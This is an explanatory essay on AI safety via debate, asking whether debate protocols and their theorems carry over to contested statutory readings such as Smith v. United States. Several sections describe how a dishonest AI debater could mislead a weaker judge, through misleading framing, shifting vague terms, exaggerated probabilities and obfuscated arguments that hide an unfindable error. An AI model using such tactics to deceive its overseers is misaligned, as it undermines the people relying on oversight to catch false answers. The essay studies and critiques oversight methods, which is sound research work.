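# Do AI Debate Results Transfer to Contested Readings of a Legal Text?

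## How AI debate works and what makes a legal reading contested

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a less capable model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that debaters would find it easier to expose a false answer than to defend one, so that a judge who could not find the right answer alone would still choose it. Researchers have since tested debate mostly on questions whose answers they already knew. But in disputes over the meaning of a statute, competent lawyers can know the text and the facts and still disagree.

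### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers train AI systems partly by reward, a score that the training process pushes the system to raise. Somebody has to decide what earns the score. If a person can do the task, the developer can record them doing it and train the system to imitate the recording. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise success, they can rate the system's attempts. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Neither approach works when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after hearing it explained. A lawyer with one free afternoon is roughly in this position when she checks a memo by a model that has processed every federal decision on a statute.

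The lawyer could ask a second system to look for flaws in the memo. But an alleged flaw may itself be a mistake, as may any objection to it, and she may not be able to tell. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural end of this regress, with the systems objecting and replying until the remaining dispute is simple enough for her to decide. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they call a judge in her position a weaker judge.

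### One debate, from question to reward

In AI debate, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither debater benefits from going easy on the other.

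Irving and colleagues illustrate the turns with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge hears only one line of objection and reply, not everything about the two places, and the hope is that two strong debaters will have steered it to the point that decides the answer. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot evaluate an expert's move but can watch two experts play the game out and see who has the higher score.

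In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument, since the rules never assign a debater a false answer and reward it for defending that answer. Experimenters often assign the sides anyway, to learn whether a truthful debater beats a lying one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, required each model to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. Its questions were about a short story that only the debaters could read. This information gap stands in for superior ability, because the debaters know more than the judge even if they do not think better.

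### Help for a judge, or a signal for training

People can put the verdict to two uses, and they make different demands on it.

One use of debate is to help someone make a decision. A lawyer might read the exchange and then rely on a memo, reject it, or remain unsure. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, so that a judge could report low confidence after a confusing or undecidable debate. They argue that debate can still be useful for oversight when it fails to settle some questions, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

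In the other use, the verdict becomes the reward in training, as Irving and colleagues intended. The model repeatedly debates a copy of itself, and training reinforces whatever tends to win. After training, the model can give a user its opening answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use, testing whether a weaker judge assigns better rewards to a stronger model's answers after hearing a critic. Mistakes do more harm here. If a judge favors confident citations, one reader of one debate may be misled, but a model in training will learn to cite confidently. "Too close to call" is good advice for the lawyer, but it gives the training process almost no information about which answer to prefer.

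To test whether the opposing debater contributes anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in this arrangement. It also reports that, in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the experimenter gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

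If consultants are made to lie half the time, a judge who believes all of them will be right in 50% of cases, whatever the consultants know. A model that usually tries to answer correctly is a much better guide, so comparing debate with a consultancy that forces lying may overstate the benefit of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes the forced lying from its consultancy condition for this reason.

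All of these comparisons need an answer key, which many papers call ground truth: a set of known correct answers against which the experimenter can score the judge. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries, and accuracy under consultancy did not improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Without an answer key, the experimenters could have reported that judges changed their minds or grew more confident, but not whether their accuracy had improved or worsened.

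### It is harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues say debate's usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

Irving and colleagues informally tried out the claim with a small game. Two people argue about whether a photograph, which the judge cannot see, shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel during the game. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green differently, so he says that the dog is lying in grass and the spot is part of a blade. The honest player replies that there should then be more green just above or below the spot. Each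 of the liar's explanations has to fit the rest of the picture, and he eventually runs out of ones that do. The honest player then reveals the pixel and wins. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play.

Debate works the same way on a mathematics problem, with no hidden picture. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25, and the judge doesn't want to count them. The opponent asks for the counts below 50 and from 50 up. The true counts are 15 and 10, so the liar has to inflate one of them to reach 26, perhaps by claiming 16 below 50. The opponent picks that half and asks for it to be split again. After at most seven splits, the liar is defending the claim that a particular number, perhaps 49, is prime, and the judge can disprove it by dividing by 7. The judge finds the error with one division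 and a few additions, without counting all the primes herself. Irving and colleagues use this procedure for ranges far too large for anyone to count.

Both games end with a check that settles the matter, either a pixel or a division, and in both one player is saying something false. The premise compares how hard it is to defend a falsehood with how hard it is to expose it, so it yields no prediction for two debaters who have each said only true things and still disagree about the conclusion. Irving and colleagues were cautious about going far beyond such games, remarking that one can easily believe in debate for questions about cats and dogs and doubt it for complex moral questions.

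### A gun, two ounces of cocaine and the word "uses"

The Supreme Court case *Smith v. United States* (1993) raises a legal question to compare with the primes example. John Angus Smith and a companion travelled from Tennessee to Florida to buy cocaine for resale. An acquaintance there, who was a police informant, told the sheriff's office about him, and an undercover officer posing as a pawnshop dealer came to her motel room. Smith showed him a silencer and a MAC-10, a small firearm that had been modified to fire automatically, and asked for two ounces of cocaine in exchange for the gun. The officer said he would try to get the cocaine and left to arrange the arrest. Smith drove off before the officer was due back, so the trade never took place, and the police caught him after a high-speed chase.

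Federal law, at 18 U.S.C. § 924(c)(1), set an additional penalty for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and "in relation to" a violent crime or a drug trafficking crime. The penalty was ordinarily five years, but thirty for a machine gun or a gun with a silencer. Prosecutors charged Smith with using the gun, not carrying it, so the thirty-year penalty depended on whether a person who offers a gun in exchange for drugs "uses" a firearm.

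Six justices held that he does. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, started from ordinary meaning. Dictionaries define "use" as "to employ", Smith employed his gun to get cocaine, and the provision does not contain the words "as a weapon". A gun has uses other than shooting, even if shooting comes to mind first. Her best argument comes from the neighbouring subsection. Section 924(d) lets the government confiscate firearms "intended to be used" in a list of offences, many of which consist of selling, shipping or exporting guns. Congress plainly treated trading a gun as "using" it there, and O'Connor saw no reason to give the same verb a narrower meaning elsewhere in the same section. She added that her reading also fit the law's purpose, since a gun offered as payment in a drug deal can instantly be used as a weapon.

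Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens and David Souter. He agreed that ordinary meaning governs but thought the majority had missed it by confusing how people can use a word with how they ordinarily do. Someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display an antique one in your hall. Scalia's most telling example, in a footnote, is a witness who once sold his grandfather's rifle to a collector and answers no when a prosecutor asks whether he has ever "used a firearm". A perjury conviction would require a false answer, and Scalia thought it obvious that this one is not false. As for § 924(d), he replied that a phrase about using guns in the offence of selling guns stretches the meaning of "use" only within that phrase.

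Nothing a debater could reveal would have ended this argument. No one at the Supreme Court disputed what happened in the motel room. Both opinions invoke the rule that undefined words take their ordinary meaning, and both cite the same precedent for it and the same page of the same edition of *Webster's*. Every justice could read the whole statute, so there was no information gap either. This is a contested reading, meaning an interpretation of a legal text on which competent lawyers who know the text and the facts disagree.

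Scalia's fallback argument was that the question was at least "eminently debatable". Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so on his view a real doubt was enough for Smith to win. The majority denied that the statute was ambiguous once one had read all of it, so the judge in an AI debate could not avoid the dispute simply by reporting that both readings are defensible.

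Fourteen years later, the Supreme Court considered the reverse trade in *Watson v. United States* (2007). Michael Watson had given an undercover agent 24 doses of a prescription opioid and received a pistol, and the question was whether he had "used" the pistol by accepting it in exchange for the drugs. Before the case reached the justices, five federal appeals courts had said yes and four had said no. All nine justices said no. Souter, now writing for the Court, observed that a boy who trades an apple for a granola bar uses the apple, but nobody would say that he used the granola. So a person who trades a gun for drugs uses the gun, but a person who trades drugs for a gun does not. The government objected that this treated the two sides of the same trade differently. Souter answered that any change was up to Congress, and he left *Smith* in place, partly because Congress had let it stand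 for so long.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but rejected that explanation, because the distinction between the two sides of a trade made "scant sense" to her. She thought the Court's 1993 decision was wrong and Scalia's dissent was right. Watson won unanimously, but the justices did not all agree on whether the 1993 decision was correct.

An experimenter could still write "yes, he used it" into an answer key for *Smith* and grade the debate's judge against it. The 1993 ruling binds lower courts, so it matters to a lawyer who wants to predict their decisions. But the key would measure agreement with six justices, and it would mark the judge wrong for agreeing with Scalia, Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg. Philosophers of law disagree about whether some further fact could make one side right.

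Suppose two AI systems debate the case, one taking O'Connor's side and the other Scalia's. If either misquotes § 924(d), the other can produce the text, and the liar loses, as he did over the number 49. Debate may help in that situation. But two careful debaters will quote everything accurately, and the judge will have to decide how much weight to give a neighbouring subsection against the way people talk. She will name a winner because the rules require one, and if the debate is part of training, her verdict will become a reward. It is unclear what remains of a promise of correct verdicts when nobody can check them.

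## What the first debate theorems prove, and relative to what

The promise that debate will produce correct verdicts comes from theorems in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Each theorem replaces the human judge with something simple enough to analyze mathematically, and what "correct" means depends on that replacement.

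### One check at the end of a very large tree

Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm, H, which takes a statement as input and outputs true or false. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that on a statement of n symbols it must finish within some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what a machine can do in practice. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so neither ever overlooks a winning move.

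Without debaters, H can settle only the questions in P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. If one debater can give H evidence, H can settle the questions in NP, where the right evidence may be very hard to find but is easy to check. If a second debater opposes the first, H can settle a still wider range of questions.

Suppose a manufacturer needs a gearbox and a motor by Friday and asks whether any single supplier can deliver both. Alice argues that one can, and Bob argues that none can. Alice names a supplier, Bob names a part, and H looks up only that supplier's delivery date for that part.

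| | Bob names the gearbox | Bob names the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Alice names North | on time | late |
| Alice names South | on time | on time |

If Alice names North, Bob names the motor and wins. So she names South, and Bob has no good reply. H checks one date and reaches the right answer to a question about all four. If South's motor were also late, the right answer would be no, and Bob would win whichever supplier Alice named.

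In symbols, Alice can win on question q when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that she has some move x for which H accepts, whatever Bob's reply y. More turns make a bigger tree. For example, if either of two couriers could bring each part, Alice could pick the courier after Bob picked the part, giving eight possible endings. Forty two-way choices produce more than a trillion endings, but H still checks only one.

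When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this kind can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a turn limit and counting the primes in enormous ranges. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play produces the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE problem into an alternating formula like Alice and Bob's.

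Irving and colleagues described these arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. A winning strategy can exist without training finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for putting learning at the centre of the theory, and cautions against concluding from the theorem that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

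For a contested reading, I would put more weight on the word "choose".

The proof starts from a problem that already has a right answer for every input, then defines H to match those answers. In the supplier example, H only has to compare a date with Friday. For *Smith*, somebody would first have to write an algorithm that could determine, at the end of any line of argument, whether offering a gun for drugs counts as using it.

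Irving and colleagues raised a related worry that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general. Counts of primes can be added, but lawyers have no agreed operation for combining evidence from a neighbouring subsection with evidence from how people talk about canes.

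### The 2018 image test

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debates, two players saw the whole digit. One committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The winner was the player whose label the judge rated as more likely. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a label in advance, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

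The players were search programs rather than trained debaters. Before each move they tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge on all of them, so their play was close to optimal. The lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies worked because players could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest player from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

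The labels that come with MNIST were the answer key. The experimenters needed them to train the judge, decide which player was honest, and score the verdicts. So the honest player had an advantage with a judge that had already learned what a 5 looks like from thousands of correctly labeled examples.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem allows for cases where the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this problem. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it would need just to solve the problem. Even a dishonest debater with unlimited computation cannot gain an advantage. The number of questions the judge must ask people does not grow with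 T.

They also represent human judgment with an oracle instead of H. The oracle is a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The problem becomes a program, possibly written in plain English, with some steps that call on the oracle. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude any study with "clear methodological flaws", and the oracle decides whether a flaw is clear. Only the judge consults actual people. They assume that the debaters can accurately predict the oracle's answers, though the debaters may lie about them.

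If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the debate has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the program, including the answers she expects from the oracle.
2. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and to the earlier steps it relies on.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking the oracle at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

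If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps before it. Bob can find that step by running the program himself and comparing his steps with hers. If every step is right, he has no error to point out. A person might therefore need to make only one judgment in a review that involves ten thousand.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no method with a single AI system can verify every program that uses an oracle. When the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, a judge without Bob to point out a wrong answer has to check every one.

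The theorem assumes that Alice can write out the whole solution in steps that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers solutions too long for that. The debaters then have to argue over larger steps, and they can run into obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find.

### When people answer differently

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. The oracle now picks a person at random and returns that person's answer, so each question has a fixed probability of a yes. Alice has to state this probability each time the program asks the oracle a question. She and Bob then generate a random number together, which neither controls, and use it to draw the answer the program continues with. Bob can stop the debate at any step he disputes. If he disputes Alice's claim that three-quarters of people would find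 a clear flaw in a certain study, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long program, so the theorem applies only to programs that tolerate them. Specifically, the program must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the program's chance of outputting yes shifts by less than K times δ. A program that averages many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but one that checks whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because a single changed answer flips the result.

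Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes that more likely. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², not with the length of the program, but it can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol work out to roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

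Suppose the judge put the question in *Smith* to randomly chosen members of the 1993 Court. The probability of a yes would be two-thirds. A debater who reported two-thirds would pass the check, and one who reported certainty because she found O'Connor convincing would fail it. The debaters would be forecasting a vote, and whoever wrote the program would have to decide how that vote bears on the statute's meaning.

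### What the model takes from a contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but these texts are long and paying experts to read each draft in full would cost too much. With debate, a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. The paper's formal model captures this problem of length and expense well, and it keeps the idea that correctness is "defined by human judgement".

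The paper acknowledges that interpreting a contract may, in the worst case, take a judge in an actual court. The model replaces that whole process with an oracle that returns an answer or a probability, so it includes neither the court nor the parties who give reasons for reading the same clause differently. The theorem does not depend on how the oracle reached its answer, or on whether a better lawyer would have reached a different one.

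*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the more vivid example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed them did not realise what a few key phrases did. The proposed remedy is an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" taking part in the drafting. Debate looks promising here, since a legislator could presumably have seen the danger once somebody pointed to the phrase. But in *Smith*, both sides had already pointed to § 924(d), and the justices still disagreed about what followed from it. If two lawyers read a clause differently before anyone signs the contract, the drafter can also rewrite it, which a court cannot do.

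### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload in bits. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the question and debate transcript combined, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The debaters can make the transcript as long as they like.

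Their method resembles the three-move debate. Any yes-or-no computation on a fixed number of bits can run on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as AND. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. If there are 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits: ten to learn which gate Bob means, one for its output and two for its inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. They use this method to prove that PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE, contains exactly the problems for which the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

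*Debate is efficient with your time* gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That is about the minimum for any problem in which every input bit can matter, and harder problems may need more. The bound for a circuit with a trillion gates is still only 43.

Each of these queries reads a single bit, though, rather than putting a question to a person, and the judge already knows what every gate is supposed to do. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem. A lawyer therefore cannot use the figure of 20 to estimate how many legal judgments she would have to make.

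### Correct relative to the oracle

All of these theorems fix the source of judgments before the debate starts, whether it is the algorithm H, an oracle or a known circuit. The correct verdict is whatever follows from that source. Doubly-efficient debate defines the honest debater as the one whose answer matches the program's output when the oracle answers its queries. The proof would still hold if some of the oracle's answers were false.

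In the earlier debate about primes below 100, the liar claimed that there were 26 and lost when the judge divided 49 by 7. Suppose instead that the judge believes that 91 is prime, though it is 7 times 13. One debater claims 26 primes, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. The other gives the true count of 25 and disputes the count for the upper half. They keep splitting the disputed range until only 91 is left, and the judge declares it prime. The debater who told the truth loses, and she had no better strategy. Relative to this judge, 26 is the correct answer, and the theorem guarantees that the debater who defends it can win.

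Scattered mistakes are easier to deal with. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps if different people make mistakes on different numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their theorems extend to an oracle that gets some questions wrong. Chen and colleagues gave a partial answer for a single AI system without an opponent. If the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, the judge needs only spot checks. They suggested making a task robust by rephrasing questions or polling several people.

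Neither measure helps if everyone in the poll learned the same wrong thing about 91. *Smith* also doesn't seem robust, because much of it depended on very few questions. If one justice's view of the neighbouring subsection, § 924(d), changes, it may no longer support O'Connor's reading at all, and she would lose her best argument.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving 2025) makes the assumption explicit. H stands for people's answers, now as probabilities, and M for the procedure built around them, including when to consult people, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. Irving assumes that M(H), the result of running the procedure on those answers, is safe even where people are systematically wrong. For a disputed statute, the corresponding assumption would be that M(H) is the right reading. A lawyer who accepts this gains an efficient way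 to find out what M(H) is for *Smith*, but one who agrees with Scalia could accept every theorem and still reply that M(H) is the wrong reading of the statute.

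## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols designed to stop them

An honest debater can know that an opponent's argument is wrong and still lose to it if neither debater can find the mistake. Researchers found this problem by having people play the debaters, before language models could debate well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would let a non-expert judge get correct answers from experts. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had found remedies for several kinds of cheating but could not fix another.

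### People playing the debaters

People who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems in front of crowdworkers who knew little, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges did poorly, partly because they paid little attention, so the team began screening judges. It kept those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team asked people to play to win, watched what they did and changed the rules. *Debate update* lists tactics and remedies but gives no figures for how often the judges were right.

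At first, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano responded by giving the debate a fixed structure. Each debater states a set of claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and one claim and its objection go forward to the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This structure allowed misleading framing. A debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the opponent had no false claim to challenge. The remedy was to add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have just said. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question.

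Debaters also used vague words early in a debate and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate, and quote any inconsistency to the judge. A human debater can't be copied, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

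Debaters can also win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the liar reports 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for reporting an accurate probability.

The last of these repairs matters most for law. Some of the physics problems were ambiguous, and Barnes and Christiano wanted to avoid debates about what a question meant, which they regarded mostly as an artefact of their set-up. They appointed a "question-definer", who could not see the debate and had the final say on what the question meant. In *Smith*, a question-definer would decide the case, because the parties disagreed only about the meaning of "uses".

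### An error that nobody can find

The earlier prime-counting game works because the opponent can count the primes himself, so he knows which half of the range to attack. Barnes and Christiano describe a case in which he cannot know which half to attack. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one has factors, but the liar claims that it has none.

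If the number has factors, the smaller of the two is below its square root. The liar cuts that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of those claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify it could factor the number, which nobody knows a feasible way to do. So the opponent guesses, and the liar cuts the chosen half in the same way. After about a thousand cuts, a single candidate remains, which the judge can check by division. The chance that every guess was right is about the same as the chance of a thousand coins all landing heads.

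The opponent can truthfully tell the judge that the liar's argument contains an error somewhere, but the liar can say the same about his. His evidence is the quick test, and the proof that the test works also has many steps, so the liar says that one of them is wrong and that she can't tell which. The judge checks a few steps on each side and finds no errors, because all of the opponent's steps and almost all of the liar's are right. If the judge rejects every argument that is said to contain an error, no long honest argument can win. Requiring the accuser to locate the error lets the liar win, because the opponent can't find the error in her argument.

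Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so it means more when nobody can find a mistake in the proof. But as far as they could tell, they could build arguments without such a telling difference for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Honest arguments on the same questions were just as unwieldy. Two of them had already reached about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

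A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without special knowledge. She picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each repetition doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one of them false. Ten repetitions give 1,024 statements, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them.

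Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument if it is either small enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They had hoped for much more. For debaters with unlimited computing power, they had used cross-examination to extend the original theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs. But if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check.

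Experts also know things they cannot lay out in steps. Barnes told Filan that debate is very inefficient at extracting knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb has worked on everything I have seen", because the judge would have to go through all the cases to check it. An experienced lawyer's sense that no court will accept a certain reading is often this kind of knowledge.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

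Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step, which is impossible when the argument is too long. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that keeps the debate short and relieves Bob of the job of finding the error. Bob only has to say how likely each sub-claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The main theorem in the first preprint contained a mistake, which three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected. In the corrected version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out these steps:

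1. Alice answers the question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how their truth or falsity goes together. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the change and loses when she got it wrong.
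4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the previous two steps on it for higher stakes.
5. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by breaking it into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she uses the same tactic on that sub-claim, he will be off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from errors this small, so she has little reason to obfuscate.

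But Bob can give the same answer when Alice is honest and all ten sub-claims in her chain are true. He can say that one of the ten is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. His estimates are consistent and imply that her conclusion is certainly false, yet each is only 10 points off, so she too can point only to small errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε. The chain of ten has ρ = 10, because ten 10% risks can add up to a 100% risk. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can make up earlier losses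 when Bob is caught.

The guarantee is that if Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument for nearly every question in a collection, then once training reaches equilibrium, she will answer all but a small fraction of the questions correctly. Her answer to any particular question may still be wrong. The equilibrium is of the Stackelberg type, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

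Finding that best response could be hard. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because that procedure needs the true answers. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For nine sub-claims, the factor is about 134 million.

When no stable argument exists, a liar still does badly on average, but an honest Alice may do badly too. Barnes objected to this in a comment on the announcement. She praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the title "a bit misleading". She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. A judge could always have protected herself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to do so without also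 ignoring honest arguments that look the same.

Irving replied that he agreed. He wanted more debates between people and better datasets, and thought most experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that their result left open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her study might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The corrected paper keeps the title and describes the protocol as one that "mitigates" the problem.

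It also says that arguments in science and law, which combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, will be stable with a small ρ. Its worked example is the one about drug studies, and I doubt that the point carries over easily to law. Prosecutors had to prove both that Smith used the gun and that he did so in relation to a drug crime. Criminal statutes are designed to require proof of every element, and more evidence for one element does not make up for a failure to prove another.

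### An objection to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the corrected paper, presents a simpler protocol. It lets Bob attack the structure of Alice's argument without knowing which part is false. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true, and her answer has to follow from them by a rule everyone accepted beforehand. If the conclusion could flip too easily, Bob says so and Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using odds he has calculated, and they continue with that one. A person judges the last sub-claim they reach.

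Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her conclusion, and the majority decides. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of them by picking at random. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper can overturn the majority, and his chance may be only one in 50. The sensitivity objection is meant for arguments like this second one.

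Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Each block gets a weight, and the blocks that contain any given sub-claim can have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have under this limit. Roughly, it is the largest number of ways to overturn the conclusion that have no sub-claims in common, although it can be a fraction. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments.

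The same calculation gives Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim. He assigns weights to the sub-claims so that each block's weights add up to at least 1, while keeping the total weight as small as possible. This minimum total equals the sensitivity, which is at most ρ. He then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims form a block, so their combined weight is at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the chance of exposing her is at least 1/ρᵈ, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times makes exposure very likely.

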